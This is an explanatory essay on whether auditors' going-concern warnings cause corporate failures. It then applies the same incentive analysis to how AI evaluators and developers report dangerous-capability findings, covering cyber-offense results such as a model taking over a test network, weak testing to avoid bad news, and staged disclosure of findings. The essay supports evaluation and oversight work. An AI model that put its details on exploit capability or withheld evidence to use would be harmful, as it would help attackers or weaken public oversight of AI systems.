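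Suppose auditors warn about 100 companies, of which 20 fail, and give no warning about 900 others, of which 18 fail. The failure rates are 20% and 2%, a gap of 18 percentage points. If 15 of the 100 would have failed anyway, the warnings caused 5 points of the gap (inducement), and the other 13 arose because auditors warned about companies that were already more likely to fail (selection). If 19 would have failed anyway, inducement accounts for 1 point, and if 8 would have, it accounts for 12. The data are the same in each case, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings.

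Researchers often try to correct for selection by comparing warned companies with unwarned ones whose published accounts look equally bad. Suppose 20% of the warned companies fail, compared with 9% of these similar unwarned ones. The 11-point gap is smaller than the gap with unwarned companies in general, but it still overstates the effect of the warnings. If 15% of the warned companies would have failed anyway, the warnings induced only 5 points of the gap. The other 6 points reflect selection that the comparison missed, because the warned companies were already more likely to fail than the unwarned ones with similar accounts.

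Comparing companies with similar accounts misses some differences between them because auditors know things that researchers don't. Auditors read confidential documents and talk to managers, so they may know that a company's bank has already refused to renew a loan. Two companies can have identical accounts and very different prospects, and the auditor will tend to warn about the one with worse prospects.

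An experiment would settle whether audit warnings hasten failure, but no regulator would tell a random half of the auditors who wanted to issue a warning to keep quiet. Economists would normally look instead for a factor that makes some auditors quicker to warn but is otherwise unrelated to whether the company survives. Papakostas and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one, because companies choose their own auditors.

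### Warned companies that survive, and failures without a warning

Papakostas and colleagues put together 20,773 annual observations of American companies from 2000 to 2014. A company counts as bankrupt here if it filed within a year of the audit report:

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 1,535 | 19,238 |
| Bankrupt within a year | 282 (18.4%) | 240 (1.2%) |
| Not bankrupt within a year | 1,253 (81.6%) | 18,998 (98.8%) |

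More than four in five warnings were not followed by bankruptcy within the year. The proportion was similar in a larger collection of 2,921 first-time warnings from 1999 to 2015, in which 16.8% of the companies entered bankruptcy within a year. Some of the others may have closed without filing for bankruptcy, sold themselves cheaply or failed later, so they did not necessarily all recover.

Of the 522 bankruptcies, 240 (46%) came without a warning. Some of these companies probably collapsed because of events no auditor could have foreseen. In other cases, the auditor may have missed the signs, or seen them and decided not to warn.

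The gap between the two failure rates is about 17 percentage points. Selection could explain all of it, with no inducement effect, because auditors are supposed to pick out the companies most likely to fail, and most of the companies without a warning were in no danger.

### Studies of self-fulfilling warnings

*The auditor's going-concern disclosure as a self-fulfilling prophecy* (Louwers, Messina and Richard, 1999) examined what happened to companies after 231 first-time warnings. It used survival analysis, which estimates the chance of failing in each year among the companies that have lasted until then. The risk of failure was highest in the first year after the warning.

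The concentration of failures in the first year after a warning is only weak evidence that warnings hasten failure. It would appear if warnings frightened lenders away, but the first year should be the worst even if nobody reads the report, because a warning is about roughly the next twelve months.

Belgium is an interesting test because companies there rely mainly on borrowing, and banks can ask borrowers for their figures at any time. Banks might therefore know a company is in trouble before its auditor issues a warning. Vanstraelen (2003), in *Going-concern opinions, auditor switching, and the self-fulfilling prophecy effect*, nevertheless found that warnings significantly increased the probability of bankruptcy. Like the American researchers, Vanstraelen had to infer cause from companies that auditors had chosen to warn.

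*Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* (Gleason, Nagle and colleagues, 2022) compared American companies that had audit warnings with others at similar risk of distress. Those with warnings were more likely to go bankrupt the following year. The difference grew around 2002, but not during the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In 2002, a series of accounting scandals had led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for companies and auditors.

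The crisis result fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory. If warnings cause companies to fail by cutting off credit, they should do the most damage when replacement credit is hardest to find. Distressed companies without warnings may also have been losing credit in 2008, which would narrow the gap between the two groups. The increase around 2002 is ambiguous too. Lenders may have taken warnings more seriously after the scandals, but auditors may also have become better at identifying companies that would have failed anyway, which would be a selection effect.

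In *Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions*, Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues (2016) tried to measure separately how well auditors' warnings predict bankruptcy and how much they cause it, and concluded that warnings do cause some bankruptcies. A later study by Papakostas and colleagues, which shares three authors with the first, is more explicit about how much the answer depends on what auditors know.

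That study starts from the fact that nobody can measure an auditor's private information. It assumes a particular amount of it, calculates the inducement effect that would best fit the data, and then repeats the exercise with other amounts. These are four of the seven cases:

| Auditors' assumed private information | Average increase in the chance of bankruptcy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
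| Very little | 10.0 points | 7.1 to 12.9 |
| A moderate amount | 4.1 points | 2.7 to 5.6 |
| A lot | 0.7 points | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| A lot, and mostly bad news | 0.3 points | 0.1 to 0.4 |

If auditors know hardly anything that isn't in the published figures, the warnings must be doing much of the damage. If they know a lot, most of the companies they warned about were already in deeper trouble than outsiders realised. The highest estimate is more than thirty times the lowest, and the data can't show which is right. (The averages are for all the companies in the sample, most of which never had a warning, so they can't be subtracted from the 17-point gap.)

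Papakostas and colleagues take the table as reasonable evidence that an inducement effect exists, because the estimated effect is above zero in every case. But their model assumes that a warning can never make bankruptcy less likely, so the positive estimates are weaker evidence than they seem. They call this assumption uncontroversial. An older method without it produced negative estimates for some companies, which they considered unreasonable, but a negative estimate is what one would expect if a warning frightened a company's managers into fixing its problems.

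The results are more persuasive about which companies are most at risk. A warning raised the chance of bankruptcy most at companies with a lot of debt, which fits the fact that some loan contracts penalise the borrower when its auditor issues a warning. Assuming a moderate amount of private information, a warning would raise the chance of bankruptcy in the most vulnerable group from 7.3% to 19.3%.

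The estimates for individual companies also show that a ratio can be misleading. Apple never had a warning, but under the same assumption the model estimates its chance of bankruptcy in 2001 at about 0.1% without one and 2.4% with one. The average estimate of the ratio between the two is 247, although the increase is only about two percentage points. For the video-rental chain Blockbuster, which did have a warning in 2009, the ratio is about 4, but the chance rises by almost eight points, from 2.9% to 10.7%.

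If warnings cause some failures, auditors would also seem better at predicting failure than they are. *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?* (Gutierrez, Krupa and colleagues, 2020) initially found that warnings alone predicted defaults about as well as a statistical model, but an inducement effect would account for part of that accuracy. In the invented example, 20 of the 100 companies failed after a warning, though only 15 would have failed without one.

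Warnings probably do cause some heavily indebted companies to fail. Loan contracts provide the mechanism, and several studies with different designs find the pattern it would produce. But selection is hard to rule out in all of them, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many companies fail for this reason. Attributing the whole gap in failure rates to warnings greatly exaggerates the harm they do.

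### Auditors who fear the effect

The possibility that a warning hastens failure can influence auditors even without a reliable estimate of the effect. An auditor who believes a warning could destroy a client that might otherwise survive has a reason not to issue it. That reason is partly decent, but the auditor also has a financial motive, since a bankrupt client pays no fees.

Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker (2003), in *Going-concern judgments*, tested this in a laboratory. People playing auditors received a forecast of whether a client would survive, and told the client whether they intended to give a clean or a going-concern opinion. People playing clients could then switch auditors. In some versions of the game, a going-concern opinion could itself make failure more likely.

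When a warning could hasten a client's failure, auditors issued fewer warnings and clients switched auditors more often, as Matsumura and colleagues had predicted with a game-theoretic model. They had also expected auditors with unreliable forecasts to give more clean opinions, although this didn't happen. But clients did switch even more often when forecasts were unreliable.

Real auditors have professional standards, colleagues and the threat of lawsuits to consider, so the experiment can't show how many warnings auditors withhold in practice. But there is evidence that real clients switch auditors after warnings. Belgian companies must keep an audit firm for three years at a time, and Vanstraelen found that clients were four times more likely to change auditors at the end of the term if the warning came in the final year than if it came in the first two.

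If auditors hold back warnings in milder cases, the warnings they do issue become more alarming. Suppose 100 companies each have a 30% chance of failing and another 100 each have a 10% chance. If auditors warn about all 200, a warning means a 20% chance of failure on average. If they warn only about the first 100, it means a 30% chance, so lenders have more reason to panic. That makes the next auditor with a borderline client even more reluctant to issue one.

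Companies that escape a warning don't become safer investments. About 10 of the 40 expected failures in this example would now happen without a warning. Investors who notice will trust a clean report less, which raises the cost of borrowing for sound companies as well. The inducement effect also becomes harder to measure, because the warned companies are a weaker group than before and selection explains more of the gap in failure rates.

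### Manso's model of credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies face the same problem more directly, because some loans tie the interest rate to the borrower's rating. A worse rating raises the borrower's interest costs, which makes default more likely and can justify the worse rating. *Feedback effects of credit ratings* (Manso, 2013) models this loop.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, an agency rates a company "good" if its chance of default is below 20% and "poor" otherwise. With a good rating, the company pays low interest and has a 19% chance of default. With a poor rating, it pays more and has a 35% chance. Either rating would be accurate if the agency gave it, so an agency that cares only about accuracy has no way to choose between them. The company and its lenders would prefer the good rating.

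Now suppose the company loses a small contract, which adds two points to its chance of default in both cases. The good rating would lead to a 21% chance, so it is no longer accurate, and the agency has to switch to "poor". The chance of default jumps from 19% to 37%. The agency's ratings were accurate before and after, though an outsider might accuse it of overreacting to a small piece of bad news. Manso shows that even an accurate agency can respond to a small shock with a downgrade of several notches, or set off an immediate default. More competition between agencies can lead to more downgrades and more defaults.

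Manso concludes that agencies should consider how a rating affects the borrower's survival as well as whether it is accurate. This is convincing before the company loses the contract, when the more favorable rating is no less accurate, but much less convincing afterwards. An agency that kept the good rating at 21% would be telling investors something false, and if it did this regularly, they would learn to discount all its good ratings.

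Auditors can face the first situation too. If Pellam would survive with a clean report and fail with a warning, either report would prove correct. Under the audit standards, the auditor must judge whether there is substantial doubt about Pellam's survival, but the standards include no guidance on how to count doubt that exists only because of the warning. A sensible auditor would try to resolve the matter before publication, for example by asking Pellam's bank to waive the clause in the loan agreement.

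In *Credit ratings and investments*, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu compared experimental markets with and without a rating agency to study the feedback effects of ratings. Ratings strongly affected where people invested, mainly by changing what they expected other investors to do and much less by changing what they thought of the company. Inflated ratings often helped, because they encouraged enough people to invest. This is an argument for optimistic ratings when a company's fate depends on confidence, but such ratings don't help investors in a company that will fail whatever they believe.

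### When managers have to disclose the doubt as well

Until 2016, American accounting rules didn't require managers to assess whether their company could stay in business, so this was left to auditors. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes those rules, changed this with an update published in August 2014 that took effect in late 2016. Managers must now consider the question every quarter, while auditors report on it once a year. Managers must disclose any substantial doubt in the notes to the accounts.

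According to the Journal of Accountancy, managers look ahead over a different period from auditors and apply a different threshold. FASB defines substantial doubt as when it is "probable" that the company will be unable to pay its debts as they fall due, but auditing standards give no such definition. According to IAS Plus' *FASB issues ASU on going concern*, some people thought auditors had been using a lower threshold, and one academic study put it between 50% and 70%.

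That range is odd given what happened to the companies. If auditors warned only when they thought failure was more likely than not, and they were right about the odds, more than half of the companies with warnings should have failed. In the American data, fewer than a fifth filed for bankruptcy within a year. Businesses can end in other ways, and some companies will have been rescued, but auditors may also issue warnings at much lower odds than they admit.

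Managers and auditors apply different tests, so they can send different messages about the same company. The retailer Sears disclosed substantial doubt about its future, but its auditor, Deloitte, gave it a clean opinion with no warning, according to Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors*. Sears later went bankrupt. Such a difference can be legitimate, because managers must disclose serious doubts even if they think their plans have dealt with them, whereas an auditor who agrees that the plans will work adds no warning. Still, someone who read only the audit report would not have learned of the doubt that Sears had disclosed.

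Auditors' warnings remained common under the new rule, but companies' accounts may have become more reliable. Matkaluk found that companies had to correct their published accounts less often after the change, perhaps because managers were collecting better information about the future. Companies also announced their earnings slightly later.

In principle, earlier disclosure by managers should reduce the effect of the auditor's warning. Lenders who read about the doubt in a quarterly report have months to negotiate before the audit report appears. But the managers' note could start the same rush to withdraw money, and a loan clause that refers to the audit report will still apply. O'Reilly's analysts also reacted to a warning even though they had strong reason to expect it.

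A bigger problem is that managers may not be candid, since they have even more to lose than auditors. *Going Concern Notes, Downsizing, and Exit* (Saruyama and Xu, 2019) reviews discouraging evidence. In an American study of managers' disclosures before the new rule, comments on the company's survival helped predict failure, but over 60% of the companies that went bankrupt within a year had made none. In Canada, only 27% of companies that went bankrupt had specifically disclosed the problem beforehand in management's discussion of the results. British directors had to make a statement about going concern, but it added nothing to other predictors of what would happen.

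Japan has required managers of listed companies to disclose these doubts since March 2003, after a wave of bankruptcies that had come without warning. The note must include a plan for dealing with the problem as well as the warning, and the auditor must check whether the plan is feasible. Saruyama and Xu found that companies publishing their first note were more likely than their peers to file for bankruptcy in the following year. They also cut their assets, debts and workforces sharply, and by more than similarly distressed companies that had not published a note.

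The companies that survived tended to stay unprofitable for a long time, although they generated more sales from their remaining assets. Saruyama and Xu suggest that managers may find it hard to make drastic cuts until bankruptcy is close. The note might help by forcing managers to commit publicly to a plan. But because every company that discloses doubt must also publish a plan, the effects of the two can't be separated in the Japanese data.

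## How expected reactions can distort an AI finding

A going-concern warning gives a company's lenders, suppliers and shareholders all reason to pull back, so managers nearly always want the auditor to stay silent. A finding of dangerous capability may also attract customers, because the capability may be what they want to buy. If an evaluator reports that the model from Calder, the invented developer, took over a simulated company network, the finding may alarm a regulator but give a security firm a reason to buy the model.

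An auditor's going-concern warning may help cause the failure it predicts, but reporting that a model has a dangerous ability can't give the model that ability. The report can still affect whether anyone gets hurt, because attackers may look for the model after reading it and defenders may fix their networks sooner.

The comparison with auditing fits other adverse findings better. Few honest customers want weak safeguards, and nobody buys a model because there is little evidence that it is safe. Calder might therefore advertise the evaluator's hacking results but fight hard to keep the same evaluator's safeguard results from being published.

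### Which way each reader pushes

| Reader | Likely reaction to a capability finding | Push on the developer | Push on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Some expect higher sales, others expect delays and new rules | Publicise the power, play down the danger | Avoid bad news close to a share sale |
| Customers | Security teams want the model; cautious buyers hesitate | Present danger as performance | Test what buyers care about |
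| Rivals | Try to match the result | Show the result but hide how it came about | Leave out the most informative evidence |
| Attackers | Look for access, or copy the method | Restrict the model and the details | Withhold methods that readers need to check the finding |
| Regulators | Demand safeguards or a delay | Stay just below the threshold on paper | Be very sure before raising an alarm |

Investors' reactions are the hardest to predict. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's share-sale filing that the company's core business plan was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. An investor who agrees could welcome a doubling of research speed, which is a warning sign under Anthropic's safety policy.

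Readers disagreed even about the filing's tone. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) highlighted the company's statement that its products could pose "existential risk to humanity". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had mentioned that risk only briefly and was downplaying the danger quite a lot. The filing's length doesn't show who is right, because companies write long risk sections partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

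Rivals mainly affect how much of the evidence the public sees. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative about Anthropic's research speed, explaining that the confidential details could help other AI companies speed up. The worry is reasonable, since a list of the methods that saved the most time would be very useful to a competitor. But the public is left with METR's conclusion and the less informative part of the evidence for it.

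The developer and the evaluator both have reason to withhold details that could help attackers. A developer can also give this reason when its real worry is embarrassment, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive it has.

A capability finding can quickly lead to demands that regulators act. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, urged governments to treat one Anthropic model as a national security risk. A developer has a reason to understate a capability if it fears new rules, or to overstate it if it expects the rules to hurt its rivals more.

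The evaluator has its own interests. Striking results attract press coverage, donors and staff, while a reputation for false alarms can lead to fewer invitations.

### How sure an evaluator has to be

A simple rule shows how these pressures work. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a probability p that a danger is real, and must either report it or stay silent. A false alarm costs the evaluator L, and a missed danger costs it M. Reporting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L and silence has an expected cost of pM, so the evaluator does better by reporting when

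p > L / (L + M).

If a missed danger (M = 9) is nine times as bad as a false alarm (L = 1), the evaluator reports any danger it thinks is more than 10% likely.

Some costs and rewards come with any adverse finding, whether it is right or wrong. A developer may cut off access because it dislikes the finding, and journalists may cover it before anyone has checked it. If A is the cost of lost access and R is the reward for a striking finding, the bar becomes

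p > (L + A − R) / (L + M).

| Situation | Change from the starting point | Evaluator reports above |
|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | L = 1, M = 9 | 10% |
| The developer ends access after any adverse finding | A = 2 | 30% |
| The public ridicules false alarms | L rises to 4 | 31% |
| The public blames evaluators for missed dangers | M rises to 19 | 5% |
| Striking findings bring attention | R = 0.5 | 5% |

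An evaluator that puts the chance of a network takeover at 20% would report this if it were under no pressure, but would stay silent if Calder had threatened its access. If losing access is as bad for the evaluator as missing a danger (A = 9), the bar for reporting reaches 100% and it never reports. If attention benefits the evaluator as much as a false alarm hurts it (R = 1), the bar falls to zero. The evaluator then raises an alarm after every test, so readers learn nothing from the alarms.

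The losses in this rule are the evaluator's, and the public's may be very different. An evaluator that loses access bears that whole loss, but only a tiny part of the damage from a cyberattack it failed to warn about. If a missed danger harms the public 99 times as much as a false alarm, the public would want to hear about any danger that is more than 1% likely to be real, and even the evaluator under no pressure would report too little.

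An evaluator can avoid some of this by publishing its probability, or its count of successes, and letting readers decide how much proof they need, since a hospital and a hobbyist need different amounts. But a headline usually has room for only one message, and a fixed category such as "contradicted" makes the choice all-or-nothing again.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a threat has raised an evaluator's standard for reporting a finding. In METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR's changes were limited to some wording, clarifications and a point of method, with no changes to its conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't suppress the review. It doesn't rule out that METR wrote the draft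 more cautiously because a veto was possible, although nothing suggests that METR did.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of hype

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, describing a leap in its ability to find and exploit security holes. Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits.

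Some people suspected that Anthropic's announcement about Mythos was a sales pitch. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a critic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that Anthropic was planting "seeds in the hype garden". Restricting a model does cost sales, but it also makes the model look rare and powerful. Anthropic had also chosen who could use the model and which discoveries to show off. A company in that position could easily gain more from announcing a danger than it would lose from a false alarm, so the announcement alone was weak evidence, and readers needed evidence from someone with less to gain.

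Britain's AISI called Mythos a step up in a field where performance was "already rapidly improving". The technology reporter Quinn stressed that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and wrote that the question was still unsettled. Both accounts were accurate, but they would have alarmed readers to different degrees. Wiblin was accused of being too alarmist in a video for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He responded in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, where he put himself at "50/50" on that question.

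In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about Mythos’ ability to find vulnerabilities and its ability to write exploits for them.

On exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were about equal, and Epoch AI found two innocent explanations for their view. The earlier of two versions of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks, so a large difference in ability could hardly show up.

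The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it (about 3.6 times that level) in May. But Glasswing had also paid for much more searching. If the organisations were searching 3.6 times as hard, a model no better than its predecessors could have produced the same rise.

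Epoch AI also looked at curl, a code library that people had already audited heavily, including with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known flaw may be far easier than finding it in a large codebase. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which vulnerabilities mattered. It concluded that the capabilities "aren't just 'hype'", but that it couldn't confirm a big improvement in every area.

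Anthropic may have benefited from the alarm and still have been right about much of the danger. Its motive was a good reason to want outside evidence, but it was not evidence that the capability was missing. Epoch AI's review appeared two months after the announcement, and governments and companies had to make decisions in the meantime. Evaluators could have prevented some of the confusion by always naming the version they tested and reporting the two skills separately.

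### An acceleration finding before a share sale

METR's 5 November review, which found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July, came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions of the company's filing from before and after the review:

| Date | What Anthropic disclosed |
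|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in the past, and "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 9 November | It did not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (in the model's system card) |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

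The last two statements are compatible, as Zinner notes, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. They could still confuse an investor who saw only one of them.

The publication dates can't show who influenced whom, so they don't establish that METR's review forced the admission of 10 November. Anthropic had given notice on 2 November, before the review appeared. But it also had the right to redact METR's text, so it had presumably read the conclusions before the public did, possibly before 2 November.

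The sale may have made Anthropic more forthcoming. A company that sells shares can face lawsuits over important facts it left out of its filing, so silence costs it more, which raises M in the reporting rule. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which fits this explanation. But investors couldn't check the forecasts behind the determination because, according to METR, the redactions kept it from sharing forecasts for future models.

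Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each and ended up offering 980 million at $83 (Ortutay, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). On 19 November the shares opened 34% above the offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price (AP, *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record*, 2026).

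The price is not evidence that investors welcomed the news about the threshold, or that they ignored it. Researchers who study going-concern warnings compare a share's price before and after the warning, but Anthropic's shares had no public price before 19 November. By then the news was nine days old and the hint that it was coming was more than two weeks old, so buyers had already taken both into account when deciding what to pay.

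Ortutay also mentions other things going on at the time, including the removal of Nvidia's chief executive, fears of an AI bubble, a backlash against data centres and the prospect of tougher regulation from a Democratic Congress. New shares also often jump on their first day because banks tend to set the offer price below what investors would pay.

The shares also moved a lot within that first day. They opened at about $111, 34% above $83, and lost roughly 13% by the close. Researchers needed many companies to measure how share prices react to going-concern warnings, and an effect of similar size on one company would be undetectable among movements this large.

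Even a reliable estimate of the total effect could mislead. If the finding made some investors expect faster progress and others expect stricter rules, their reactions might cancel out and leave the price unchanged, even if both were strong. Anthropic's debut therefore can't support an evaluator's claim that adverse findings are harmless to developers or a developer's claim that they are valuable.

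### Weaknesses in unnamed algorithms

Between 30 November and 5 December 2026, the public learned of two sets of AI findings about cryptography that were easy to confuse. Developers, not outside evaluators, made these findings, but readers faced the same problem of judging a danger from a short announcement.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers, written by an internal model, about lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. One described a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. Anthropic named the mathematical problems and published the proofs, so outsiders could work out how widely the attack applied.

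The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, quickly found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two US standards based on lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

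The other findings concerned cryptography that people already use. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum standards. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards.

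NIST and the panel had assessed the lattice papers, so nobody should quote their assessments as reassurance about the unnamed algorithms. For those, the public relied on statements from the two companies and from governments. The most useful outside statement came from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). The agency doesn't sell AI models, so it had less reason than the companies to exaggerate.

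Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reported that Bitcoin's price fell sharply. It also relayed a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. That was good news for banks, but it may have been bad news for Bitcoin, which relies on a different kind of cryptography, elliptic-curve signatures. Suppose a Bitcoin holder thought the weakness was equally likely to be in RSA, in elliptic curves or in something else. Ruling out RSA would raise the chance that it was in elliptic curves from one in three to one in two.

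A link between the announcement and the price is more plausible for Bitcoin than for Anthropic's shares, because Bitcoin already had a public price and its value depends directly on cryptography. But we can't tell from one fall how much of it was due to the finding, to guesses about the algorithm or to Bitcoin's usual volatility.

Naming the algorithms would have avoided alarming the owners of unaffected systems, though it could also have shown attackers where to look. The companies did identify standards that network owners could safely switch to. They also moved their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Changing a company's cryptography is expensive, so this was better evidence that they took the weaknesses seriously than the wording of their statement.

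### When publishing leads to less testing

A developer can avoid reporting bad news by never looking for it. Rules that force developers to publish their results can make this more tempting.

Suppose a company, Calder, thinks there is a 30% chance that a test will reveal a dangerous capability. A clean result would be worth 2 in extra sales. A bad result would cost Calder 10 if it had to publish, but would be worth 3 if it could keep the result private and fix the problem early.

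| Rule | Expected value of testing to Calder |
|---|---|
| Calder can keep a bad result private | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3 |
| Calder must publish every result | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6 |

The publication rule was supposed to inform the public, but it makes Calder better off not testing, and then neither the public nor Calder's own engineers know about the problem.

This is an argument for also penalizing the failure to test. In the example, any penalty above 1.6 would be enough. It could be a fine, or customers could refuse to buy untested models. A prominent disclaimer on those models would help too.

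Calder could still test badly. If a rule requires only that it test for hacking, a two-million-token budget and a basic command line might be enough to comply, and would probably produce a reassuring score. The rule therefore also has to specify how much effort goes into the test. Outside evaluators have a similar incentive to test weakly, since one known for trying hard and publishing everything may get fewer invitations than a gentler competitor.

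Developers also have more incentive to measure and report some dangers than others. Customers pay for hacking skill, so developers have a commercial reason to measure it well and publish the result. Far fewer customers would pay for help with dangerous pathogens, and almost no honest customer wants weak safeguards. If developers respond to these incentives, the public record will be most complete for the dangerous capabilities that customers will pay for. Outsiders can't count tests that developers never ran, so the size of this effect is unknown.

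### Writing the headline

Reactions to a finding depend heavily on its shortest version, because many readers see nothing else. On the day METR published its study of research speed at Anthropic, AP (2026) summarised it as showing that the company was developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This is a fair summary of the central estimate, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and the low end would be much less dramatic.

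METR (2025) described how it chose the wording for a randomised trial in which experienced software developers were slower when they could use AI tools. Its staff expected people to overgeneralise the result and claim that AI was useless. Many of the staff also believed that AI was advancing fast and that the world was unprepared.

One option for METR's staff was to lead with the lesson they thought most reliable, that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The evidence for this was stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, whose confidence interval came close to zero. But if the staff were wrong about AI's abilities, playing down the slowdown would have misled people. Another option was to publish the data without a takeaway, but hurried readers would then have made up their own.

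METR put the slowdown in the title of the main chart because the study had measured a real effect. It fitted as much context as it could into the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size of the projects, and the numbers of people and tasks. METR had learned from an earlier paper on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Many readers thought that paper was about all tasks, when METR meant only software tasks that a computer can score. That paper discussed the limitation at length, but METR later wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post.

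A headline about a dangerous capability is harder to misread if it includes the test conditions and the success rate. "Model takes over company network" could cause panic, and "Model shows progress on cyber tasks" leaves out what the model did. "Model takes over an undefended test network in two of ten attempts" is still short and much clearer.

METR also tries not to seek attention at the expense of understanding, and accepts that it will sometimes lose influence as a result. This amounts to setting R to zero in the reporting rule. Readers have to take the policy partly on trust, but the slowdown study is some evidence that METR follows it, because METR gave the most prominence to a result that was in tension with its own earlier work.

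## What to publish, what to withhold and whom to tell first

An evaluator can release findings in stages. People who need time to defend themselves can hear first, and the details that would most help an attacker can come out last or not at all. Software security is a close match, since researchers who find flaws have argued for decades about whom to tell and how long to wait. Financial auditing offers little guidance because investors normally all get the auditor's report at once.

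### A release in five steps

Suppose the evaluator has confirmed that the model from Calder, the invented developer, can take over a small company network. The table shows one way to release the finding. It is not an established standard, and the times are rough suggestions.

| Step | What the evaluator sends | Time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual check by the developer | The full draft and the evidence for it | One to two weeks | Calder disputes the verdict instead of the facts, or stalls |
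| Notice to people who can reduce the harm | What the model can attack and how to defend it, without the method | The same day if the danger is urgent; up to 90 days before publication if someone has to write a patch | The news leaks, or only well-connected companies hear it |
| Notice to government | The result, the method and the logs | Within days of confirming the result | Officials do nothing, or keep the method for their own hacking |
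| Public statement | The verdict, the test conditions, the number of successes and a note on what is missing | About a month after the factual check, or later if a patch is pending | It is too vague to check, or detailed enough to copy |
| Later release of detail | The prompts, tools and evidence held back earlier | On a date, or after an event, named in the public statement | Everyone forgets |

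The factual check is for errors such as the wrong model version or a misread log. If Calder accepts the facts but dislikes the verdict, it can publish a reply. The deadline should apply whether or not Calder answers, because otherwise Calder could delay the report by not answering.

An urgent warning shouldn't wait for the factual check. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, they told the US government before telling the public.

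If Calder's model broke in through an unknown flaw in a real router, the evaluator can tell the manufacturer, which can fix it. But if the model exploited reused passwords and old software, there is nobody in particular to warn, because every company with those habits is at risk. A national cybersecurity agency can warn them, but a warning to that many companies is in effect public.

The evaluator should contact the router's manufacturer directly rather than rely on the government to do it. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to report a software flaw to its maker or keep it secret for intelligence work, so officials may not pass the warning on.

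Until publication, the evaluator also has to keep what it knows confidential. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. Staff learn that even confirming they have no access to a model can reveal confidential information, and that they shouldn't bet on public prediction markets on subjects where they may have inside knowledge.

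### Attackers, rivals and embarrassment

A developer might want to keep a detail out of a report because publishing it would help attackers, reveal a trade secret or embarrass the developer. Only the first two are good reasons, and evaluators should treat them differently.

The evaluator should ask what a detail would let attackers do that they couldn't do before, or could do only more slowly. Attackers who see Calder's success rate learn that the model is worth trying, while the exact prompts and tools would save them a week of work. The evaluator should usually publish the success rate, because defenders need it and attackers with access to the model could soon find it out themselves, but can publish the prompts later.

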